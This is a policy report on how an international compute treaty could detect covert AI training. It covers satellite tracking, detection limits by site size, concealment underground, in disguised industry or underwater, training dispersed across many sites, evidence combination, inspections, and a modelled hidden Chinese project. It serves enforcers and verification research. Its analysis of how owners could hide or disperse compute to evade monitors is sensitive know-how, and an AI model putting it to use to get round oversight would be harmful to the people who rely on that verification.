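Epoch estimates the number of chips at a site by dividing its IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the server and network. This requires knowing the type of chip, which satellite images can't show, so Epoch usually infers it from what the owner had bought about three months earlier. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At Colossus 2, the newer of the two Memphis sites,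 Epoch's figures give 0.85 kilowatts. Someone who knew only a building's power could therefore be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of 2.5. That error would matter if the site were close to a limit, but hardly at all if the limit were as low as 16 H100-equivalents.

### What share of the world's chips Epoch has found

The 15% figure that Koopmanschap and Barten gave in July 2026 was already out of date. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes it from Epoch's website as an estimate for November 2025, when the project began. By September 2026 the share had reached 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

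Epoch chooses which sites to look for, so this figure is not a detection rate and does not imply that the other half of the world's chips is hidden. Epoch gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and its coverage is still concentrated in the United States. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch's data, counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Epoch also acknowledges that it misses many sites below 100 MW, which together could hold significant computing power.

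The rapid rise from 15% to 46% suggests that much of what was missing in 2025 was missing only because nobody had yet done the work to find it. But Epoch's method relies heavily on announcements, permits and news reports, and the owner of a covert facility would announce nothing. Most of the sites Epoch has found belong to owners who were willing to let the public know about them, or at least did little to prevent it. An intelligence agency has informants and better satellites, but it would be looking for sites with far fewer public clues.

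### A test on smaller sites

Epoch concentrates on large sites, so its record doesn't show how small a data centre an outsider could recognise. For that, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on Joshua Clymer's 2025 *Data Center Classifier*, which identifies data centres in satellite images. They report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

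Four misses are very weak evidence, because a tool that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also contained no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it can't show where in that range the tool begins to fail.

The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret too, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of large sites. If there were 20, a tool that misses 14% of large data centres would still have about a 5% chance of recognising all of them. The score also leaves out how many ordinary buildings the tool mistook for data centres, which would determine how much work it left for inspectors.

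Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents for reliable detection rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Their other argument, based on the cooling equipment, is more convincing than the test.

### From 100,000 chips down to 100

The table shows an undisguised site at progressively smaller sizes. Most of the figures for power and comparable buildings come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who took their counts of data centres from a 2023 survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. The last column uses the H100 training times calculated earlier.

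| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide with at least this power | Limit it could reach in 9.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | large arrays of cooling towers, chillers or both | no separate estimate, but fewer than in the row below | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 | 10²⁶ FLOP |
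| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | roughly 1,325 to 30,000 | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | a few packaged air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP |

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to overlook. Huawei's site at Horinger is somewhat smaller, and Epoch puts its cost at $6.4 billion. Epoch estimated its capacity from abroad using satellite images, company disclosures and knowledge of Huawei's chips. Few other buildings use as much power as a site this large, and those that do, such as smelters and the largest cryptocurrency mines, are mostly well known.

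A building of about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, can hold 10,000 chips, but they still give off 10 MW of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this much heat from such a small building reveals the site. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. But almost all of the country's nearly six million commercial buildings are below that size, so well over 100,000 of these smaller buildings have a tower. The type of tower is therefore a more useful clue, because a 10 MW site needs tall arrays on the ground, whereas some ordinary commercial buildings have small packaged units on the roof.

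The survey found 1,325 data centres of this size, few enough for an inspectorate to check one at a time, and most of their owners would presumably have declared them. The true number is probably higher, because the survey missed many private company data centres and Chinese facilities.

Between 10,000 and 1,000, the main visual clue, cooling towers and large water-cooled plants, disappears. These make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, so a 1 MW site would normally use air-cooled chillers. Such chillers are standard on hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices, and buildings with central chillers account for 19% of American commercial floor space. Electricity use is no more helpful, because a large hospital or a cold store can also draw a steady megawatt. Nobody appears to have counted the data centres of this size, so the range in the table reflects only that there must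 be more of them than 10 MW sites and fewer than 0.1 MW sites.

A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. One commercial model comes with two to six cooling units, which release heat through outdoor condensers like those used for ordinary air conditioning. Similar equipment is on 43% of American commercial buildings. The site would draw 100 kilowatts, so its power use could also go unnoticed among the millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States.

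Sharper pictures would not help much. Aircraft and drones can photograph details a centimetre across, and from an angle, but even a perfect photograph of an air-cooled chiller doesn't show whether the building underneath is a hospital or a data centre. Aircraft also need access to the airspace, which a hostile government can refuse. Other sources also provide less information about small sites, which employ fewer people and attract less press attention.

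Outward signs are therefore much better suited to enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP than one of 10²⁴. An enforcer of the 10²⁴ limit would be looking for sites of 100 to 1,000 chips. It could still use satellites and meters to check a building that somebody had reported, but it could not expect to find an unreported one in a city this way.

Detection fails below a certain amount of power, and how much computing fits under that threshold depends on the chips. A site with 10 MW of IT power would hold about 4,800 H100-equivalents with chips like those at Horinger, or nearly 12,000 with the mix at Colossus 2. If chips keep getting more efficient, developers will be able to train larger and larger models in a building that looks like any other, even if the enforcer's sensors don't get worse.

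## Sites that are hidden or dispersed

Nobody can conceal a data centre completely, because it has to take in power and release heat. But an owner can choose where the heat comes out, disguise the site as something else, and spread the chips across several locations.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although they expect searchers to find most undisguised sites of that size. They rate satellites, aircraft and power records as partly useful against a concealed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and as ineffective against one with 10,000. By these ratings, satellites are less likely to find a concealed site than an undisguised one a tenth of its size. Sites in this size range could break limits of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, so concealment is a problem even for the loosest proposed limits.

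The evidence for this is thin, because the ratings are judgements and are not based on tests of concealed sites. Koopmanschap and Barten list active concealment among the under-investigated parts of their work and say that what it could achieve is very uncertain, but they think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide.

### Underground, disguised and underwater sites

The signs that remain depend on the kind of site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) compares underwater sites with sites on land that are either underground or disguised as ordinary industry. The table combines this comparison with the physical signs of any data centre.

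| Kind of site | Construction | Operation | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground | Excavation is visible but resembles mining or civil engineering | Power must still go in and heat must still come out | Staff and deliveries use an ordinary entrance |
| Passing for industry | Little to see beyond ordinary building work | Heat, cooling equipment and power use remain, but appear to have another cause | Staff and deliveries look normal |
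| Underwater | Shipyards, cable-laying ships and crane barges are visible | Very little is visible from above | Ships may have to return to the site |

Teague and colleagues think a site disguised as an industrial plant is the easiest of the three to set up. But its cover story has to account for the power it uses. A smelter that uses 100 MW also takes in raw material and ships out metal, so an analyst could check whether the goods match the electricity. This check is much less useful at 1 MW, because many ordinary businesses use that much power.

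An underground site hides the building and perhaps the cooling equipment, but a large one still has to release its heat. Searchers would look for more heat or power use than the apparent mine or tunnel needs. Teague and colleagues expect both kinds of land site to be harder to find than an underwater one during construction, but easier to find once running.

They judge the underwater route less likely than either alternative on land. However, they examined only the underwater route in detail, and their case for the land sites is a short argument without measurements. The ranking is plausible, but it doesn't show how often a search would find either kind of land site.

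### The underwater case in detail

An underwater data centre is a set of sealed capsules on the seabed, cooled by the surrounding water and connected to the shore by a cable. Microsoft ran one off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It had 864 servers and drew 240 kilowatts. Only the Chinese company Highlander now operates them commercially.

Teague and colleagues ask whether a state could use this design for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw about 70 MW. Servers and network equipment would raise this to about 150 MW, and newer, denser hardware might raise it to 200 MW. That is more than 600 times the power of Microsoft's capsule. They assume 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. No independently verified underwater capsule has drawn 2 MW, but Teague and colleagues consider the power supply and cooling feasible.

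It might seem that a thermal satellite would easily see 200 MW of heat, but moving water dilutes it. A rough estimate of the warming is:

temperature rise = heat released / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

Thermal images are worth checking for calm waters but not for most open coasts. Even in quieter ocean basins, the surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5°C. Teague and colleagues calculate that a compact site releasing 200 MW of heat would warm the surface by as much as 0.3°C only if the current were slower than about 0.17 metres per second, and coastal currents are usually faster. In calm water, such as a lake or a sheltered inlet, a 150 MW site could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which would stand out.

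Satellites have tracked warm water for up to 100 kilometres from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases the water at one point on the surface. SatVu's thermal camera is sharper, but it doesn't record the infrared bands that analysts need to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air. The satellites that do record them have much coarser pixels.

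Sound is a somewhat better sign. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that the whole site would be quieter than a single offshore wind turbine. The US Navy's fixed underwater microphones can detect faint sources hundreds of kilometres away, but they rely on a deep layer of the ocean that carries sound unusually well. Existing data centre capsules are in water no more than about 35 metres deep, where sound fades faster. Teague and colleagues calculate a detection range of 3 to 60 kilometres and consider 5 to 20 kilometres more realistic.

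A country's territorial sea extends 22 kilometres from its coast, so the sensors would probably have to be inside it. They would also pick up the same hum from ships, offshore platforms, wind farms and pumping stations. Confirming that the source was a data centre would probably take a sonar survey of the seabed. Teague and colleagues think an agreement would have to explicitly provide for such a survey, and they add that a state that refused this clause would attract suspicion.

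Construction is easier to watch. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables a site of this size needs. The capsules are pressure vessels, like submarine hulls, and Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards could make them. Satellite photographs of the yards can reveal unusual production. Commercial ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and radar satellites can find ships that have switched theirs off, a technique already used to enforce fishing rules and sanctions.

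This makes the search much smaller, but the search has to happen at the right time. If a cable was laid before the agreement began, there would be no laying work to observe, and a cable laid alongside normal commercial work might not stand out. The yards would also be harder to watch if capsules became a common factory product.

### Repairs as a sign

Large training runs break down often. The most detailed public data, according to Teague and colleagues, come from Meta's training of Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights. Meta used 16,384 H100s and reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, converts this to one failure for every 50,000 hours of chip time. If the rate were the same at other sizes, the interruptions would come about this often:

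| H100s at the site | Time between interruptions |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 minutes |
| 10,000 | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 2 days |
| 100 | 3 weeks |

Meta published these figures in 2024, and newer chips and networks may fail more or less often. Rahman still relied on them in 2026, as did Teague and colleagues.

When a part fails, software can often restart the training run on other machines and leave the repair for later. But broken parts accumulate, and some common repairs, such as reseating a connector or cleaning dust off a fibre-optic cable, have to be done by hand. A large site therefore needs technicians and spare parts for as long as it runs. On land, this looks like normal workplace activity, so it helps investigators mainly by increasing the number of people who know about the site. A site with 100 chips might need only an occasional visit.

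Repairs are a much bigger problem under water, where nobody can open a capsule without bringing it to the surface. Fewer than 1% of the servers in Microsoft's capsule failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft attributed this to the dry nitrogen inside and to the absence of people who might knock or unplug something. But the capsule contained no graphics chips of the kind used for AI training, and Teague and colleagues point out that nitrogen does not prevent the optical connection failures that disrupt large training clusters.

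Repeated visits by ships would probably give an underwater site away. These visits are a less certain sign than those during construction, because a state could install enough spare equipment to work around many failures. It would then need fewer visits but more chips, which would widen the gap in a chip count.

### How training can spread over many sites

An owner could also split the chips among sites that are each too small to attract attention. Slow communication between sites used to make this impractical, because the chips in an ordinary training run exchange updates after every batch of text. If several sites each hold a copy of the model, each has to send and receive an update for every weight.

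Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, over a typical home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. Each exchange of data would take about eight days, and the full training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take roughly 5,000 years.

Low-communication methods let sites exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many batches before the sites average their changes. In the published tests, sites could process up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss in quality.

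Other methods make each exchange smaller. A site can send only the largest changes, round them to fewer digits, and save the rest for a later exchange. In *Streaming DiLoCo*, the sites also keep training while they exchange data. Clark, in *Import AI 398*, reports that this version reduced the required bandwidth about a hundredfold with a negligible effect on quality. He argues that such methods undermine policies that depend on watching large data centres.

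Training across many sites is still less efficient, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

### The largest runs so far

According to Rahman in May 2026, Covenant-72B is the largest published run of this kind by training compute. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers trained this model, which has 72 billion weights, over ordinary internet connections. They processed 30 batches between exchanges and compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146, which together reduced the data they had to send by a factor of about 4,400. A similar reduction would shorten the 5,000 years in Epoch's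 example to a little over one year.

The model scored about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, on several standard tests. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models were trained on different data. Each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents. Each of these small clusters of data-centre hardware would have been slightly above the limit of 16 in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

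The company 0G Labs (2026) disputes the record, saying in a press release that it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025. The number of weights alone does not show how much compute the training took. In June 2026, Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion weights on thousands of chips of different kinds, including some in gaming computers, according to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). That is closer to the popular idea of pooling home computers, but the model was much smaller.

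Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs over the internet were of a similar size in December 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that the largest models had used about 1,000 times as much compute. The gap may have changed since. The compute used in the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the largest models. At those rates, internet training would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch considers this unlikely before the end of the decade because small developers would struggle to assemble enough chips.

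This is only partly reassuring for an enforcer, because Epoch is writing about volunteers and small companies, whereas a state or a large company could buy the chips. Enforcement also depends on how close a run's compute comes to the limit, which may be far below the frontier. Covenant-72B used about half the compute that the strictest proposal would allow, but less than a two-thousandth of a 10²⁷ FLOP limit.

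### What dispersal does to enforcement

Rahman modelled how much training someone could do across sites that each stay within the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published that limit in its draft treaty, so his results count against his employer's proposal. He assumes ordinary internet connections and up to two years of training. The table's last column gives the amount of efficient training in a single data centre that would produce an equally good model.

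| Limit the run would reach | Estimated cost of hardware | Equivalent training in one data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Under the lowest, strictest limit, dispersing a training run takes two sites and would cost about as much as a house in an expensive city. Dispersal becomes far more expensive as the limit rises. At the highest limit it takes several thousand sites, and at 10²⁶ FLOP about four-fifths of the compute is wasted compared with a well-designed run in one place, so most developers would find dispersal a poor way to cheat under a loose limit.

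The upper figures are extrapolations. Rahman based his efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights, but his scenarios involve up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumes that the developer has enough good training text. He considers the general finding robust but says the exact values are very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. The result for 10²⁴ FLOP is much closer to what Covenant-72B has already demonstrated.

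A site with sixteen H100s would be hard to detect. The chips draw less than 20 kilowatts, far below the level at which a building's heat or power use looks unusual. At Meta's failure rate, such a site would have an interruption only about every four months. Monitoring internet traffic would not help much either. Rahman rates it very low because most traffic is encrypted and a normal household connection could carry the volume needed.

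Finding one of the sites would also achieve less. A cluster below the limit may be legal, unlike an undeclared one above it, so the enforcer would have to show that it was part of a larger run. Shutting it down might not stop the run, because newer methods let a run continue after losing some of its sites. Rahman cites Google's method in Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, as an example.

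Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt training run could be spread across about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would still be enormous, so satellites could find it like any other large data centre.

Hiding or dispersing training sites mainly weakens enforcement that relies on finding them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the physical signs of the largest training runs could fade within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. It cites Mueller's more radical argument that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that controlling it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general.

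Rahman is less pessimistic because a developer who disperses training across sites needs at least as many chips, and usually more. A chip registry would therefore work at least as well against 1,000 small sites as against one large one. The weak point is the stock of older chips that no registry covers, since a distributed run can combine them with newer ones. Rahman also recommends that the 16-chip limit account for a cluster's memory as well as its speed. He estimates that a developer would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about half as much again.

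More sites also mean more purchases, more deliveries and more people who know about them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work among its six main verification methods, and treats satellite images only as a supplement. An enforcer facing a dispersed network would probably have to start with a missing shipment or a person, and then look for the building.

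## From a suspicious site to a finding

A missing shipment or an odd pattern of heat gives an enforcer a reason to look at a building. Before acting against the owner, the enforcer needs to be confident that the building holds undeclared AI chips, and usually needs to persuade other governments too. Most suspicious buildings will turn out not to hold any, because covert facilities are much rarer than buildings that resemble them.

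### Why one test is not enough

Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that could hold a covert facility, and exactly one of them does. The enforcer screens them all with satellite images. This screening catches a covert facility 95% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of innocent buildings. That sounds accurate, but 1% of 9,999 is about 100, so there are about 100 false alarms for at most one real site:

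chance that a flagged building is the site = 0.95 / (0.95 + 100) = 0.9%

An enforcer who raided a building on this evidence would almost certainly raid the wrong one. But the list is short enough to check in other ways. Say that electricity records catch 90% of covert facilities and wrongly flag 5% of innocent buildings, and that records of equipment purchases catch 90% and wrongly flag 2%. If the tests are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in the next no more likely, the numbers develop like this:

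| Evidence against the building | Chance that the covert site is still on the list | Innocent buildings still on the list | Chance that a listed building is the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 95% | 100 | 0.9% |
| Satellite images and electricity records | 86% | 5 | 15% |
| All of these and purchase records | 77% | 0.1 | 88% |

These rates are invented for the example, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones for concealed AI sites. But the pattern holds for any reasonably good tests. Three imperfect tests together can justify more confidence than any one of them could alone. However, at the example's rates, an enforcer who requires a positive result from all three will miss the covert facility almost a quarter of the time (second column).

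The example also assumes that a covert facility exists. If the chance of that were only one in ten, the same three results would leave the enforcer only 43% sure. If a chip count shows that 50,000 chips are missing, the enforcer has much better reason to think a facility exists. A search for smaller sites would have more candidate buildings, and having 100,000 candidates instead of 10,000 would also reduce the final figure to 43%.

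### When the tests share a mistake

Real tests are rarely independent. A refrigerated warehouse has large outdoor chillers and draws steady power day and night, so it could look suspicious in both satellite images and electricity records. Suppose many of the 100 false alarms were refrigerated warehouses, and the electricity records flagged half of the 100 instead of 5%. Fifty innocent buildings would stay on the list, and the chance that a given listed building was the site would rise to 1.7% instead of 15%. After the purchase records, the chance would be 43%, but an enforcer who wrongly treated the tests as independent would believe it was 88%.

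Several tests can also miss a site for the same reason. An owner careful enough to bury a data centre will probably also give it its own power supply, so both satellite images and utility records may show nothing. Using several tests offers little protection against such an owner if they all rely on carelessness.

*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper from MIRI, the institute behind the strictest draft treaty, argues that several detection methods together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a dispersed training operation secret. Combining methods helps more when they fail for different reasons, so the best additions to satellite images and power records are sources that don't depend on heat or electricity.

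### Informants, interviews and intercepted messages

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats its six main methods as separate layers of evidence. According to the paper, a full version of any one could verify compliance alone, and using several would compensate for each one's weaknesses.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Engineers have not solved all the technical problems, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
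| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and check it against the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and a trusted cluster repeats part of the declared work | Somebody has to make and install the sensors and build the trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff get a protected way to report violations and a reason to use it | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
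| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other governments can't easily check the evidence |

The taps and sensors need equipment at the site, and a chip's log is useful only if somebody can read it. The owner of a covert facility can avoid these checks by not declaring the site. The three remaining layers depend on people, and they are the closest to being ready because they don't need new technology.

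The chance that somebody reports a site depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a one in 500 chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so within the year is then 63% if 500 people know about the site and 4% if 20 do. The true rate is unknown, and a government could lower it by choosing loyal staff, isolating them or threatening their families. But a site with 100,000 chips needs builders, technicians and suppliers as well as researchers, and it is hard to vet all of them thoroughly.

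Frontier AI researchers are a small enough group to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Their draft treaty would have governments interview these researchers and run whistleblower programmes for them, mainly to enforce its limits on research. The interviews could also help expose a covert facility, which would have to recruit from this group. An agency might notice that several experts had left their jobs and could not explain what they were doing now.

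Technical spying may become less reliable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence easy to collect but flood the world with disinformation and noise, and argues that human sources will therefore matter more. AI may also weaken the security of electronic communications, which would help an agency intercept messages about a covert facility but make its informants easier to expose. The article adds that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their informants.

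Financial and shipping records have a better public track record, which comes from chip smuggling cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that smugglers had diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Prosecutors and journalists had therefore found traces of a little under half of the smuggled computing power if the median is right, and less than a fifth if the true total is at the top of the range. That is a respectable share given that the smugglers were trying to hide, but much of the evidence appeared after the chips were gone.

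### Inspections at short notice

A site visit can settle a suspicion when other evidence is inconclusive. In a challenge inspection, one party to an agreement demands a visit at short notice because it suspects another party of violating the agreement. Scher and colleagues list these inspections as one way to find existing chips, along with supply-chain tracking, compulsory reports, power monitoring and intelligence work. The agreement they propose would also support separate verification by the United States and China, so that neither government had to rely on the other's conclusions.

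The Chemical Weapons Convention, an arms control treaty, offers a model for inspections. A member state can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country and can take up to 108 hours after that to let them into the site. While they wait, the inspectors can check vehicles that leave. No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a demand is an open accusation.

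Under the draft treaty, an undeclared cluster is itself a violation, so inspectors of a suspected AI site would mainly need to establish whether it holds one. They could compare the serial numbers of any chips they found with a list of missing chips. If the owner had removed the chips before the inspection, the heavy power supply and cooling would probably remain, which would be suspicious but less conclusive.

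The host may also refuse entry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation, and that other parties could presume the host was hiding something worse, as in nuclear non-proliferation. A refusal is weaker evidence the more often innocent hosts refuse. If the enforcer thinks a building has a 15% chance of being the site, and guilty hosts refuse 95% of the time and innocent ones 20%, a refusal raises the chance to about 45%. That would justify more pressure, but an attack would still be slightly more likely to hit an innocent target than a guilty one.

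Innocent hosts may refuse an inspection because inspectors learn more than they came to find out. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts how this problem helped to defeat a full ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political rather than technical judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, weighed against the opportunities for spying. The negotiators never agreed, though the number of visits was not their only dispute. The treaty that governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

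If inspectors in the example of the 10,000 buildings had only the satellite list, they would need 14 years to visit all 101 buildings on it at the quota of seven visits a year, and 34 years at the quota of three. Electricity records would cut the list to about six buildings, which they could visit within one year at the higher quota or two years at the lower. Better evidence beforehand can make up for a smaller quota, as long as the evidence is independent.

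Daley argues that better monitoring creates new problems. The access a government needs to judge whether a rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses in the rival that it could exploit in a later crisis. If inspectors see less, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. AI makes this worse because software that is better at finding violations in monitoring data is also better at working out unrelated secrets from the same data. Better detection could therefore make a government less willing to be inspected.

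This argument is strongest for declared data centres, where an authority would check records of chip use for months or years. Daley's own example is an agreement under which the United States and China must declare large training runs, and a joint technical body compares chip records and asks for access when something looks wrong. A search for a covert facility can be less intrusive, since an inspector can count chips without seeing any code. But false alarms also put secrets at risk, because some of the innocent buildings on the list will be military or intelligence sites, which the host will have good reasons to keep foreigners out of. Tests that shorten the list before anyone visits therefore help protect those secrets.

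Daley also points out that monitoring can't create a shared interest in restraint. If a government believes that a lead in AI would give it a lasting advantage, it has little reason to let a rival watch it gain that lead.

### Whether the finding comes in time

Evidence that arrives after the training run ends is much less useful, because the owner could already have copied the model elsewhere. Iran's two best-known uranium enrichment plants give some idea of how long a state can keep a large building project secret.

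| Site | Work began | Public exposure | Time hidden from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | 2000 or 2001 | August 2002 | roughly one to two years |
| Fordow | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | roughly two to three years |

An Iranian exile group exposed Natanz. Fordow became public when the American, French and British leaders announced it, a few days after Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency it was building a new plant. Western intelligence services had known about Fordow for some time, so public exposure can come well after discovery. The date construction began at Fordow is disputed. Iran said it was the second half of 2007, but the agency had satellite images showing work in 2006 and some between 2002 and 2004. Two cases are a small sample, and it excludes any sites that were never exposed.

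Getting inspectors to the site took more time. The agency's inspectors first visited Natanz about six months after the exile group's announcement, and Fordow about a month after its exposure. These delays did limited harm because neither plant was enriching uranium yet. Fordow did not start until around the end of 2011, more than two years after it was exposed.

An AI data centre would leave enforcers less time. A large one takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, and 100,000 H100s then need 9.5 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the project would take between 27 and 40 months. An enforcer who exposed it as quickly as Natanz was exposed would probably find it still under construction. If exposure took as long as Fordow's, it might come during the training run or even after it.

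Small sites give the enforcer less time. An owner could install 1,000 H100s in an existing building and reach 10²⁴ FLOP 29 days after switching them on. If installation took three months, the whole project would take about four, far less time than it took for either Iranian plant to become public. Even the six months between the exposure of Natanz and the first visit would be too long.

### A model of a hidden Chinese project

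In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to track AI chips and slow down development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Because neither government trusts the other, the forecasters modelled how much computing power China could hide.

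Their estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement starts, and that China and the United States both carry out their plans equally competently. Under the model, China could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. When the scenario was published, the median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that someone discovers the project later. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

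Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly through the size of the data centres and the manufacturers' customer records. The untraced 1.5% is slightly above the top of the model's range, so it is a cautious assumption. Alexander says the forecasters calculated that a covert project with this much computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems at an accelerating rate.

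An enforcer would have less time under a compute treaty. At the speeds used earlier, 500,000 H100s would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months and 10²⁴ in about an hour and a half, so the covert project in the scenario would break the loosest proposed limit almost at once. It is slow only compared with the enormous legal data centres around it, which devote about half their computing power to AI research. The same hidden chips would matter more under a treaty that froze legal development. The AI Futures Project accepts this in a reply to critics, writing that a covert project with 100,000 chips would confer little advantage under Plan A but might confer more if the world had dismantled its chip industry.

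The forecasters had differing intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they think further research could improve the analysis considerably. They expect that somebody would very likely detect a project of this size eventually. In the scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no such project exists, partly because of much better lie detectors and ways of monitoring AI that protect privacy. If those technologies don't work as well as hoped, an enforcer would have to rely on sources much like the ones available now.

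Some critics think a covert project would be harder to hide than the model suggests. In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one critic estimated a more than 70% chance that espionage would uncover such a project. He was assuming a world so worried about AI that it had already destroyed its most advanced chipmaking machines. He offered no calculation, and his figure still leaves up to a 30% chance that espionage would miss the project. He also suggested that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a project lasting more than a decade would have to replace its chips at least once, and each purchase would be another chance to detect it.

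Others worry that a covert project could move faster than the model predicts. Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research, so a hidden team could use every new method without inventing it. This is one reason the forecasters would let legal AI progress mainly through more computing power, which a hidden team can't copy. Their critics reply that a sufficiently efficient new algorithm might make a modest number of chips dangerous, a possibility that no estimate based on counting chips could rule out.

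*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different objection, that Plan A describes in detail how governments would watch each other's computing but gives them no procedure for settling disputes about the evidence. When the two sides in the scenario disagree about a risky line of research, their presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other. The critique contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar stations can give a clear signal that missiles are on their way. Experts would probably argue about signs of a dangerous AI project.

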